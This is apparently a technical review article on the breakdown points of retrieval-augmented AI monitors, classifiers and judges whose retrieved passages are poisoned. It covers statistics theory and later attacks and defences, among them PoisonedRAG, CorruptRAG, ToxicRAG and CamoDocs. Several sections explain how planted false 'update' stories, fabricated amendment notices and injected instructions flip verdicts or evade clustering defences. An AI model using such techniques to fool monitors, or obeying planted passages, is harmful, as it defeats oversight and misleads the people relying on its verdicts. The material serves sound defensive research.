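# Breakdown points of AI monitors, classifiers and judges that read poisoned retrieved text

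## Breakdown points, retrieved context and poisoned passages

In robust statistics, the breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must corrupt to make the estimate arbitrarily bad. The same measure applies to AI systems that look up documents before they judge something. For example, a moderation model might have to label a forum post "violation" or "no violation". The post contains an unfamiliar phrase, so the system searches a document collection and gives the model the ten best-matching passages to read before it answers. Anyone who can add to that collection, say by editing a wiki or putting up a web page, can try to plant some of those passages without changing the post. The breakdown point is then the smallest share of the ten passages that an attacker must control to change the label.

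### How retrieved text reaches a verdict

Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits it into two phases. In the retrieval phase, a retriever ranks the collection against the query q and returns the k most relevant passages, p₁ to pₖ (k is ten in the moderation example). In the generation phase, the system joins an instruction i, the query and the passages into one text, and the language model produces its response r from that text: r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ), where ⊕ means "followed by". The model therefore receives the operator's instruction and text from a stranger's web page in the same string.

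Systems that give verdicts this way are called classifiers, monitors or judges. A classifier picks a label from a fixed list, as the moderation model does. A monitor watches inputs, outputs or events and decides whether to raise an alarm. A judge grades another model's work, usually with a score for each of several qualities. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) explains that developers use language models as judges because human grading is too slow for their development cycles. The roles overlap, since a classifier that runs on live traffic is also a monitor.

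### Where the measure comes from

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). Much of the later argument about its meaning took place in one journal issue. In *Breakdown and Groups*, Davies and Gather (2005) argued that comparisons of breakdown points are useful only among estimators that share a certain symmetry. Hampel (2005), Genton and Lucas (2005), He (2005), Rousseeuw (2005) and others replied, each under the title *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*. A good part of the exchange concerns bounded estimates, which include yes/no verdicts.

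In his reply, Hampel recalled how he came up with the breakdown point. His thesis used a linear approximation for the effect of slight contamination, and he wanted a number for how far from the clean data that approximation would be of any use. He chose the distance at which the estimate first becomes unbounded. As a rule of thumb, he found the approximation very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

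Hampel's definition concerns whole probability distributions. David Donoho and Peter Huber popularised a version for finite samples in 1983, and that version suits ten passages better. Let x be a sample of n values and T an estimator, meaning a rule that turns a sample into a number. The adversary may overwrite k of the values with anything at all. As Davies and Gather write it, the finite-sample breakdown point is

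ε*(T, x) = (1/n) · min { k : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞ },

where the supremum runs over every sample y that differs from x in at most k places. Some authors count the largest share that an estimator survives instead of the smallest share that ruins it. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) do so, and they give 4/10 for the median of ten values where Davies and Gather's formula gives 5/10. Both figures describe the same median, which withstands four bad values and can fail at five.

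Huber proposed his contamination model in 1964, and researchers still use it alongside the breakdown point. In the notation of Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, the data follow F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH, where F₀ is the clean distribution, ε is the contamination rate and H is any distribution the adversary chooses. If F₀ has mean zero, the mean of F is ε times the mean of H, which can be arbitrarily large.

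Under Huber's model, bad values turn up at random and the adversary chooses only what they look like, while under the replacement definition the adversary sees the whole sample and picks which values to overwrite. An attacker who can run the same searches as the target system is closer to the second kind of adversary. Hampel called Huber's model too narrow in theory, though he thought it captured the most important departures from an ideal model. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, considered the set of disturbances it allows too small to be realistic.

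### Ten numbers

Suppose ten sources each rate the severity of a post, and the clean ratings are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The mean and median are both 5. An adversary who wants a high result replaces the ratings with 1,000 one at a time, starting with the lowest. The trimmed mean in the table discards the two smallest and two largest values and averages the other six.

| Ratings overwritten | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
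|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 104.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 204.5 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 304.1 | 172 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 403.7 | 337.8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 503.2 | 503.5 | 504 |

One bad value is enough to ruin the mean, because every value enters the sum at full size. With a million in place of 1,000, the mean after a single change would be 100,004.8. The trimmed mean holds as long as it discards every planted value, so it withstands two and fails at the third. The median depends only on the two middle values when the ratings are sorted. With up to four planted values, both middle values are still clean ratings, so the median can shift but stays within the range of the clean data. A fifth planted value takes one of the middle places.

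For large samples, these breakdown points approach 0 for the mean, 1/2 for the median and α for a trimmed mean that discards a share α at each end. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023) list all three in *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*. The geometric median extends the median to points with several coordinates, such as scores for accuracy, tone and completeness. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the data points. In one dimension it is the same as the ordinary median, and Davies and Gather confirm that its breakdown point also reaches 1/2 in higher dimensions. Acharya and colleagues use it to combine the scores of several model judges.

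The median is less precise than the mean on clean, normally distributed data. Its efficiency relative to the mean is 2/π, or about 0.64, so a median of 100 observations is roughly as precise as a mean of 64. A high breakdown point also doesn't rule out harm from contamination below that point. Schroth and colleagues simulated 32 agents that learn a shared model by combining one another's estimates. Their attack sent values small enough to escape rejection but large enough to pull the result as far as the combining rule allowed. The small errors added up over many rounds, and every rule they tried diverged, including the median. The median's drift from 5 to 7.5 in the table is a mild example of harm below the breakdown point.

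### Why no such estimator passes one half

The limit of one half holds for translation-equivariant estimators, for which adding a constant θ to every data point adds θ to the estimate, so that T(x + θ) = T(x) + θ. The mean, the median and nearly all other measures of the centre have this property. Rousseeuw dates the bound to work by Donoho in 1982.

The proof is by contradiction. Assume that some equivariant estimator T survives any five replacements in a sample x of ten values, so that the estimate always stays within some distance M of T(x). Adding a huge θ to five of the values gives a mixed sample w. Since w differs from x in five places, T(w) lies within M of T(x). But w also differs in only five places from x + θ, the sample in which all ten values have moved. Subtracting θ from every value of w therefore gives a sample that differs from x in five places, so by equivariance T(w) must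 also lie within M of T(x) + θ. Once θ exceeds 2M, no number can satisfy both conditions. The estimator fails because half the data fit one centre and half fit another, and equivariance gives no reason to prefer either.

Davies and Gather illustrate the median's collapse with twenty values around zero. They add about 200 to a different value each time. After nine changes the median is still near zero, and at the tenth it jumps to about 100.

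The limit disappears without equivariance. He gives the simplest construction, which is to compute any estimate of location and then cut it off at −n and n. The result is always finite, so it never breaks down under the formal definition, although one extreme value may still push it to the cut-off. He considers such constructions mathematically legitimate but contrary to the spirit of the breakdown point, which he describes as the smallest contamination that makes a statistic "totally uninformative or unusable".

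### From estimates to verdicts

A moderation label has two possible values, so it cannot go to infinity either. Verdicts therefore need a different definition of breakdown, because under the literal definition every classifier would have a perfect breakdown point, including one that an attacker controls completely.

Genton and Lucas proposed that an estimator has broken down when it no longer conveys any useful information about the clean data. Their main example comes from time series, where a single enormous outlier can drive the least-squares estimate of a coefficient to zero. Zero is an ordinary value for that coefficient, but the estimate is now zero whatever the clean data were. By analogy, a moderation model has broken down if the planted passages make it answer "no violation" to every post. Xuming He similarly suggested that a classification rule fails when it does no better than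 a random guess.

Davies and Gather rejected the information-based definition because it relies on a continuum of possible values, whereas any statistic a computer produces takes only finitely many. Genton and Lucas conceded that discrete, finite outputs would need a different treatment. Davies and Gather also objected that the definition ignores the size of the error. Under the definition, a rule that always estimates male life expectancy at 75 years is broken from the start because its output doesn't depend on the data, yet an insurer could tolerate its error, whereas always estimating 65 would be ruinous.

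They handle bounded outputs by naming the bad values in advance. Breakdown then occurs at the smallest contamination that lets the adversary reach one of them. For a two-valued verdict, the obvious bad value is the opposite of the verdict on clean data, so breakdown becomes a flip, a change of verdict caused by changing the context but not the item being judged. The breakdown point of an item is then the smallest share k'/k of its k passages that an adversary must control to flip the verdict. A classifier that ignores its passages will never flip, so the breakdown point means little without the classifier's accuracy.

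Under this definition, each item has its own breakdown point. Suppose the moderation system takes the median of the ten ratings above and reports a violation when the median exceeds a cut-off. The clean median is 5, so the verdict is "no violation" for any cut-off above 5. With a cut-off of 5.2, one planted rating changes the verdict, and with a cut-off of 7, the attacker needs four. The median's breakdown point is one half in both cases, but the verdict can change when the share of planted ratings is well below that.

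Statisticians already knew that a breakdown point can depend on the sample. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the example of the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread equal to the median distance of the observations from their median. For eleven distinct values, its breakdown point is 5/11. In one sample where five of the eleven values are 1.3, it is 1/11, because changing one more value to 1.3 makes the measured spread zero.

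Majority votes behave the same way. Acharya and colleagues mention the standard result that a vote over yes/no outputs tolerates corruption of less than half the votes. That holds only if the honest voters agree. If ten passages each yield a vote and the clean tally is 10–0, an adversary has to overwrite six to reverse it. If the clean tally is 6–4, overwriting two of the six is enough, even though the other eight passages are still honest.

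The number of poisoned passages an attacker needs also depends on the direction of the flip. Ylvisaker (1977), in *Test Resistance*, defined separate resistances to acceptance and to rejection for statistical tests. A moderation rule that reports a violation when at least three of ten passages support one has the same asymmetry. An attacker needs three passages to get an innocent post reported when none originally support a violation, but eight to clear a guilty post when all ten do.

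### What the attacker controls

Breakdown points are based on the number of poisoned passages, k', among the k that the model reads. An attacker plants documents in the collection from which those passages are retrieved, where the poisoned share can be far smaller. Five planted documents in a collection of a million have a corpus share of 0.0005%. If all five are among the ten passages retrieved for a given post, their context share, k'/k, is 50%. The retriever determines how the corpus share translates into the context share. Xiang and colleagues leave out retrieval and assume that the attacker has already placed k' passages among the k, at any rank. They then study how the model responds. They expect k' to be small in web search because an attacker is unlikely to capture every top result.

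They also separate an attacker who injects new passages from one who modifies existing ones. Injected passages push the lowest-ranked honest passages out of the top k first, without changing the order of those that remain. A modifier can choose which honest passages to corrupt, as the replacement definition allows. If the four dissenting passages in the 6–4 tally rank last, two injected passages displace two of them and the tally stays at 6–4. The injecting attacker then needs six passages to flip the result, while a modifier needs two.

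Many retrieved passages are honest but uninformative. Xiang and colleagues argue that a robust answer is possible only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. With three useful passages, four irrelevant ones and three planted ones, seven of the ten are honest. A robust answer is still impossible, because even a careful human with nothing else to go on could not tell which three to believe.

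Planted passages work in one of two ways. In knowledge poisoning, they contain a false claim, for instance that the phrase in the forum post is a harmless regional greeting. In prompt injection, they contain text that the model follows as an instruction, such as a command to return a particular label. Other passages may contradict a false claim, so the number of planted passages matters. If the model follows an injected instruction, one planted passage in ten determines the verdict whatever the other nine contain, and the breakdown point for that item is 1/10, as it is for the mean.

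### Proofs and measured attacks

A researcher can learn where an item breaks in two ways. One is to attack it and report the attack success rate, the share of targeted items on which the attacker obtained the output they wanted. The other is to prove that no set of k' passages, whatever their wording, could produce that output. Rousseeuw calls breakdown "a worst-case concept", and only a proof covers the worst case, because an attack that fails may just have been a poor one. Xiang and colleagues point to a long record of defences that looked sound until someone designed an adaptive attack, one built with knowledge of the defence.

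Their certificate uses a measure M(r', a) of the quality of a response r' against a reference answer a. A defence is τ-robust on a query if M(r', a) ≥ τ for every response the attacker can cause with k' passages. If answers are either right or wrong, M is 1 or 0, and the average of the certified values over a test set is the certified accuracy. A certified accuracy of 80% at k' = 1 means that 80% of the items stay correct whatever single passage the attacker plants, even if it uses an attack nobody has thought of yet.

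An attacker has infinitely many passages to choose from, and no one can test them all. A proof of robustness therefore requires a system whose structure limits what any passage can do. For example, if a system reads each passage separately and counts one vote per passage, one planted passage can change only one vote. A model that reads everything in a single prompt has no such limit built in.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the breakdown point, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack flips the moderation label with three planted passages out of ten, the breakdown point for that post is at most 3/10. If a certificate guarantees that one planted passage cannot flip the label, the breakdown point is at least 2/10. A failed attack with two passages would change neither bound.

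## How the retriever sets the poisoned share of the context

The number of planted documents that reach the model depends on how the retriever ranks them, and researchers have measured this on collections of millions of passages.

### Five documents among millions

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to rank documents. An encoder turns the query and every document into vectors called embeddings, and a similarity function scores how well each document matches the query. The score doesn't measure whether the document is true.

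Natural Questions (NQ), a benchmark of real Google queries, comes with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Five planted passages would make up about 0.0002% of the collection. If the retriever drew ten passages at random, it would return a planted one for about one query in 54,000. But an attacker targeting a particular query can write passages that match it better than anything already in the collection. If all five reach the top, their shares of the context are as follows.

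| | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus share | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| Context share | 100% | 50% |
| Context share ÷ corpus share | about 536,000 | about 268,000 |

In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, the corpus share would be about 0.00006%, but the context shares would be the same. The size of the collection affects the context shares only if the collection contains unpoisoned passages that outrank the planted ones.

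In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give an example in which four of five planted passages reach the top ten. The query is how many episodes season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer is 23, and the planted answer is 24. The top-scoring planted passage has a similarity score of 1.406, compared with 1.216 for the top-scoring honest passage, a note about audience ratings. The planted passages take ranks 1, 2, 7 and 8, so they make up 100% of the context at k = 2 and 40% at both k = 5 and k = 10.

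None of the six honest passages in that top ten gives the number of episodes in season 4. The four planted passages make up only 40% of the context, but they are the only ones that answer the question. This context therefore fails Xiang and colleagues' condition that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones.

### How often planted passages arrive

Su and colleagues planted five passages per query and tested five retrievers on NQ and HotpotQA. HotpotQA has 5.2 million passages, and answering its questions requires several facts. The table gives the percentage of queries with at least one planted passage in the top k.

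| Retriever | NQ, k = 1 | NQ, k = 5 | NQ, k = 10 | NQ, k = 20 | HotpotQA, k = 1 | HotpotQA, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 59 | 85 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Contriever-MS | 88 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| DPR-Single | 54 | 77 | 83 | 90 | 83 | 97 |
| DPR-Multi | 47 | 78 | 86 | 94 | 83 | 97 |
| ANCE | 66 | 85 | 89 | 93 | 97 | 100 |

Every retriever returned at least one planted passage among its top ten for at least 97% of HotpotQA queries and 83% of NQ queries. These figures date from December 2024, and the retrievers are older. The figures don't measure the poisoned share of the context, because a query counts as a hit whether one planted passage is retrieved or all five are.

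The hit rate was also a poor predictor of the damage. Su and colleagues scored answers by F1, which combines accuracy on the questions a model answered with accuracy on all questions. On NQ, GPT-4 scored 60.0 with DPR-Single and 44.9 with Contriever, as expected from DPR-Single's lower hit rate. On HotpotQA, DPR-Single again had the lower hit rate, but GPT-4 scored 29.3 with it and 36.2 with Contriever.

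### Guiding passages and padding

Su and colleagues also wrote "guiding" passages in the same way as the planted false ones, but with the correct answer. Retrievers usually ranked the guiding passages higher than the false ones. On NQ, DPR-Single returned at least one of five guiding passages in the top ten for 97% of queries, compared with 83% for the false ones. The researchers suggest that correct passages may look more like the retrievers' training data.

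They then mixed zero to five planted passages with zero to five guiding ones. The guiding passages consistently offset the false ones and helped most when the context was heavily poisoned. Ordinary retrieved passages helped much less. In a separate test, the context held one planted passage, and the rest were the top-ranked passages from the clean collection. Increasing k lowered the planted passage's share of the context but barely improved the answers.

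Su and colleagues hypothesise that in small contexts the number of planted passages matters more than their share. The *Chicago Fire* example suggests this is because extra passages that don't answer the question increase k without giving the model evidence against the false answer, whereas a guiding passage contradicts that answer. But an operator can't simply add guiding passages, because writing them requires already knowing the correct answer.

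### Larger collections

A larger collection contains more unpoisoned passages that might outrank a planted one. To measure how much this helps, Qian (2026, *SilentRetrieval*) created one planted document for each of 3,452 NQ queries, added them all to collections of different sizes, and recorded how often a query's own planted document reached the top ten. Attack success is the share of queries for which Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older and fairly small model, endorsed the false answer.

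| Passages in collection | Corpus share of all planted documents | Planted document in top ten | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The top-ten rate fell by only 12.2 percentage points when the collection grew 210-fold. The corpus shares in the table also overstate the attack on any one query, because each query has a single planted document, which is one in 21 million in the largest collection.

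Attack success fell further, by 18.3 points. Qian suggests that legitimate passages dilute the planted document's influence even when the retriever returns it. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the model read only the top five passages in Qian's standard setup, so a document that slipped from rank four to rank eight still counted as a top-ten hit but never reached the model. The results for the two largest collections also come from a sample of 1,500 queries.

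Changing the ranking method had about as much effect as enlarging the collection. On a collection of 361,000 passages, Qian added a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each candidate document together. The reranker cut the top-ten rate from 84.6% to 73.2%, but an attack adapted to it raised the rate to 79.4%.

### Retrieving more passages

*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied k in an attack that plants ten documents about a controversial topic. The attack tries to shift the stance of answers to a network of related questions, 146 per topic on average. As k rose from 1 to 9, the share of queries with at least one planted document in the context rose from 17.0% to 41.8%. The average shift in stance peaked at 20.4% near k = 7 and fell to 18.0% at k = 9.

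A larger k gives planted documents more chances to enter, but each one makes up less of the context. A single planted passage is the entire context at k = 1 and a ninth of it at k = 9. Gong and colleagues attribute the decline from seven passages to nine to the extra benign passages, but extra passages had little effect in the padding test by Su and colleagues. The results may differ because honest passages about a contested topic are more likely to address the question than honest passages about an obscure fact. The evidence for a peak is thin, though, since the decline appears only in the last step.

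The choice of retriever mattered more than these changes in k. With k = 5 and the attacker promoting the topic, the BGE retriever returned planted documents for 44.5% of queries, while the newer Qwen3-Embedding returned them for only 16.3%.

### Planting more documents

Gong and colleagues also varied the number of planted documents per topic. Increasing it from five to fifteen raised the average stance shift from 13.8% to 25.4%, but twenty documents raised it only to 28.6%. Planting more can even weaken the attack when a defence looks for groups of similar documents.

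*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested CorruptRAG, an existing attack that normally plants one document per query, against TrustRAG, a defence that clusters the retrieved passages by their embeddings and removes suspiciously tight clusters. The attack's success rate on HotpotQA queries fell from 30.0% with one planted document per query to 8.3% with ten. CorruptRAG builds its documents from a fixed template that contains the query, so ten of them have very similar embeddings.

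Some of this clustering is unavoidable. Jung and colleagues prove that for any set of documents,

mean squared distance to the query = mean squared distance to the set's own centre + squared distance from that centre to the query.

On a number line with the query at 0 and two documents at 1 and 3, the left side is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The centre is 2, so the right side is 1 + 4 = 5. Documents must be close to the query to rank highly, and the closer they are, the less they can spread out.

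The same equation applies to honest passages, so a tight cluster is weak evidence of an attack. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a benchmark of questions about fictional news events, which a model can't answer from memory. With no attack, TrustRAG still removed 91.5% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%.

CamoDocs, Jung and colleagues' own attack, spreads its documents as far apart as it can while keeping them retrievable. With ten documents per query, it succeeded on 29.1% of HotpotQA queries against TrustRAG. Ten documents are more than enough to fill their five-passage context, and the researchers report that the attack violates the honest-majority assumption that voting defences rely on.

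### RAGPart and RAGMask

Defenders can also try to reduce k' before the model reads anything. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways. The attacker they consider takes a document unrelated to the query and adds a small amount of text that makes the retriever rank it highly.

RAGPart works in four steps:

1. It splits every document into N fragments and computes a separate embedding for each.
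2. It forms every possible mix of s fragments and averages their embeddings. Each document now has C(N, s) embeddings, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from N.
3. It runs the query against each set of mixes, which gives C(N, s) ranked lists.
4. It passes on the documents that appear in the most lists.

The method relies on dense retrievers' tendency to give a fragment an embedding similar to that of the whole document. A clean, relevant document should therefore rank well in almost every list, while a planted one should rank well only when the added text dominates the mix.

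Pathmanathan and colleagues count the mixes that an attacker can win. Suppose n of a document's N fragments contain poison, and a mix misleads the retriever only if it includes at least two of them. The number of misleading mixes is

x = C(N, s) − C(N − n, s) − n · C(N − n, s − 1).

The second term subtracts the mixes with no poisoned fragment, and the third subtracts those with exactly one. RAGPart keeps out a single planted document if x is less than half of C(N, s).

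Five fragments, two of them poisoned, give ten possible mixes of three. One mix contains no poison, six contain one poisoned fragment and three contain both. The planted document appears in three lists and the honest document it displaces still appears in seven, so the defence holds. With a third poisoned fragment, x rises to seven and the condition fails. If the system instead joined the text of the fragments before embedding it, one poisoned fragment might be enough to mislead a mix, and two would then affect nine of the ten mixes.

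For several planted documents, the analysis assumes the worst case, in which no two appear in the same list, so each displaces the lowest-ranked honest document from a different set of lists. If the number of planted documents is a, the condition becomes x < C(N, s)/(a + 1). In the example, two planted documents take three lists each and leave the honest document with four, so it still wins. Three planted documents leave it with one list, and the condition fails.

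The calculation also depends on the premise that one poisoned fragment can't mislead a mix. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that a fragment could dominate the average only if its embedding were unusually large, which would be hard to achieve and easy to detect. This is plausible for known attacks, but it doesn't rule out every text an attacker might write. They also assume the lists would contain the same honest documents if there were no attack.

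RAGMask looks for the added text within each document. It first retrieves more candidates than it needs, then hides one short stretch of each candidate at a time and recomputes the similarity to the query. If the similarity falls by at least a set threshold, RAGMask deletes that stretch. For example, with a threshold of 0.10, it deletes a stretch if hiding it lowers the document's score from 0.80 to 0.50. RAGMask then ranks the cleaned documents again and keeps the top ones. An unpoisoned document can also lose text this way if its relevance depends on one sentence.

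In tests with two collections, four retrievers and four kinds of attack, both methods reduced how often the retrievers returned poisoned documents. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, while RAGMask kept more of the relevant documents but needed more computation. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method stops a false document that is genuinely on topic. A passage that names the wrong capital of France is relevant to a question about the capital of France, and so is any fragment that contains the claim. The planted *Chicago Fire* passages are also false but on topic.

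### What a per-context breakdown point says about the collection

If an item's breakdown point is 3/10, an attacker must get at least three planted passages into its top ten retrieved passages. This minimum is the same for a collection of any size, but the share of the collection it represents varies. Three passages are 3% of a 100-passage company handbook and about 0.0001% of the NQ collection. Researchers who poisoned pretraining data also found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, but the mechanism differs because training on those documents changes the model's weights.

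The minimum also applies to each item separately, and an attacker can reuse documents across items. Gong and colleagues calculate that their attack needs 6.8 documents per 100 target queries, compared with 500 for PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that writes five for each query. If the system splits documents into chunks, one long planted document may supply several of the passages retrieved for a single query.

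How often such an attack succeeds depends on the retriever. Qian's attack plants one document per query, which reaches the top ten for 74% of queries in the largest collection, but one document can't flip an item with a breakdown point of 3/10. An attacker who plants five might flip it, but the hit rates that Su and colleagues measured don't show how often three or more are retrieved together. An operator would need to measure how often the deployed retriever returns each number of poisoned documents, using attacks designed for that retriever.

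## Models that read all retrieved passages in one prompt

Most systems join the retrieved passages into one prompt and let the language model weigh them, with no stated rule for how much each passage counts. The model's answer may follow the majority of passages, the most assertive passage or what the model learned in training, and this may vary from one question to the next. Such a system might behave like a mean, a median or neither.

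In an experiment with ten retrieved passages, a model that worked like a median would rarely change its answer if four were planted and would almost always change it if six were, provided the honest passages agreed. If the model worked like a mean, one planted passage would be enough to change the answer, provided its wording gave it far more weight than an ordinary passage.

### PoisonedRAG

Much of the later research builds on the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who runs OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and adds a few texts to the collection. The attacker can't read the collection or query the language model. In the harder of two versions, the attacker can't access the retriever either.

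Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for each planted text. The text must rank among the top k for the question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the false answer when it reads that text alone (the generation condition). They reason that a text that meets the generation condition will also make the false answer more likely when the model reads it with other passages.

With five texts per question in the NQ collection, the attack succeeded on 97% of the targeted questions. Five rival attacks stayed below 70%.

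The 97% is weak evidence about the breakdown point, because five planted texts can fill a five-passage context. Even when unpoisoned passages remain, few of them may support the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini check which of the top five passages supported the correct answer for each of 50 NQ questions, with no attack under way. Most questions had fewer than three supporting passages, and only a few had four. Three planted passages would therefore outnumber the supporting ones for most questions.

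PoisonedRAG succeeded on 22% to 46% of questions, depending on the dataset and the model, when Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, limited it to one poisoned text per question in a five-passage context. They used smaller models and much smaller collections than the original experiment, so the number of texts alone doesn't explain the drop from 97%.

### One planted document

CorruptRAG, the single-document attack mentioned earlier, comes from Zhang and colleagues. They argue that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer, and that planting so many takes more effort and is easier to detect. A CorruptRAG document presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. The AS variant uses a fixed template, and in the AK variant a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose.

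Lu and colleagues extended this idea with ToxicRAG, whose documents invent events that supposedly changed the answer and name institutions that supposedly accept the change. They compared it with both versions of CorruptRAG, with PoisonedRAG and with AuthChain, planting one document per question for every attack. AuthChain, which Chang, Li and colleagues introduced in *One Shot Dominance*, is a single-document attack that builds a chain of false evidence and cites an authority. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates, in percent, across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

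| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46 | 22–46 | 34–43 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 47–58 | 39–49 | 28–45 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 73–77 | 55–63 | 58–62 |
| AuthChain | 80–83 | 67–70 | 53–61 |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91 | 74–80 | 61–63 |

Every row has the same number of planted documents, so the differences come mostly from what the documents contain. On NQ, attack success rose from at most 46% to at least 86%. This sensitivity to content makes the model more like a mean than a median. Unlike a planted rating in a mean, an update story also gives the model a reason to discount the honest passages, because their disagreement makes them look outdated.

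The NQ test was easier for the attacker than the ratio of one planted passage in five suggests. The index held only 115 to 127 honest passages for 100 questions, or little more than one per question. Passages about other questions filled most of the context, so the planted passage usually competed with about one relevant honest passage.

MS MARCO was a harder test, with 9,139 honest passages in the index. ToxicRAG got at least one planted document into the context for only 66% of the questions, and those contexts held about one planted document on average. The attack still succeeded on 61% to 63% of all questions. Assuming it can't succeed without a planted document in the context, it succeeded at least 92% of the time when there was one. The breakdown point for those questions is at most 1/5.

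These results come from single runs. In a second run with the same retriever, context size and Llama 3 8B model, ToxicRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 56% on MS MARCO questions and from 88% to 71% on NQ questions. The 17-point drop on NQ is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads over the next-best attack, so the order of the strongest attacks is uncertain. At 56%, ToxicRAG would still have succeeded on about 85% of the MS MARCO questions where the retriever returned a planted document.

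Update stories also worked on a system for building regulations. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested LightRAG, an open-source framework that retrieves both text passages and entries from an automatically built graph of facts. The collection was the UK government's guidance on building regulations. In three case studies, the attacker planted a fabricated amendment notice, which in one case changed the minimum width of an escape stair from 800 mm to 900 mm. All 18 answers repeated the false figure and stated that an amendment had replaced the original.

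The answers usually also quoted the original figure, describing it as the earlier rule. The scoring therefore recorded no successful attacks and marked many of the answers correct, although a reader would have applied the false figure. A monitor that returns one label can't give both answers, so the same notice might flip the label.

### Adding planted passages one at a time

Two experiments varied the number of false passages and kept the rest of the setup fixed. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) retrieved three passages per question and altered up to three of them before the model read them. The alterations swapped names or numbers or inserted a "not". Each altered passage replaced an honest one, as in the replacement definition of breakdown. The model was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the 37 distinct questions concerned well-known facts. All figures are percentages.

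| Altered passages | Correct answers lost | Answers with an altered value | Model declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 of 3 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 of 3 | 54.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 of 3 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

The results show no sign of a threshold at one half, since the model lost over a third of its correct answers when only one of the three passages was altered. But in many of those cases it didn't give the false claim instead. The model declined to answer more often as more passages were altered, and it repeated an altered value in only 15% of runs when all three were. Whether declining to answer counts as a success for the attacker depends on the system. It would if a moderation service published any post its model couldn't judge.

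The prompt instructed the model to answer only from the passages, and the model followed this instruction strictly. It answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages, but when it received three true passages on unrelated subjects, it declined to answer every time. Its own knowledge therefore offered little protection against false passages, even on questions it could answer correctly without passages.

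A simple model of the dose response gives each altered passage an independent chance p of spoiling the answer. The chance that at least one of m passages succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.357, the rate for a single passage, the formula predicts 58.7% for two passages and 73.4% for three. Fasolino measured 54.0% and 72.0%. The fit is close, but there were so few questions that the 95% intervals are 40% to 67% for two passages and 52% to 92% for three, so other curves would also fit. The formula also requires p to be the same for every question and unaffected by how many honest passages remain.

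The LightRAG experiment doesn't fit the formula. The thesis by He reports attacks on 150 questions with one, three and five planted passages each. The table gives percentages averaged over the two halves of the question set. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for one passage.

| Planted passages | Share of cited references | Correct value missing | Attacker's value given instead | Predicted under independence |
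|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 37 | 13 | – |
| 3 | 32 | 48 | 16 | 35 |
| 5 | 42 | 61 | 24 | 51 |

Attacks with five planted passages succeeded less than half as often as the formula predicts. One likely reason is that some questions' answers flip more easily than others. If the first planted passage flipped the answers to 13% of questions and the other answers never flipped, adding more passages would have no effect. The planted passages for a question also support the same false value, so a model that has reason to reject one has reason to reject them all.

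The rise from 13% to 24% came from a change in the mix of evidence, not from better retrieval, because every answer already cited the planted passage when there was only one. Citations of unpoisoned passages also rose, from about 3.5 to 7 per answer, so the planted passages added to the correct evidence and didn't replace it. Planted passages never made up a majority of the citations, but with five of them, the correct value was missing from about six in ten answers.

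The wrong answers were also hard to spot by tone. The attack reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but reduced the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points. An operator who trusts confident answers would accept most of the errors.

### Eight passages against two

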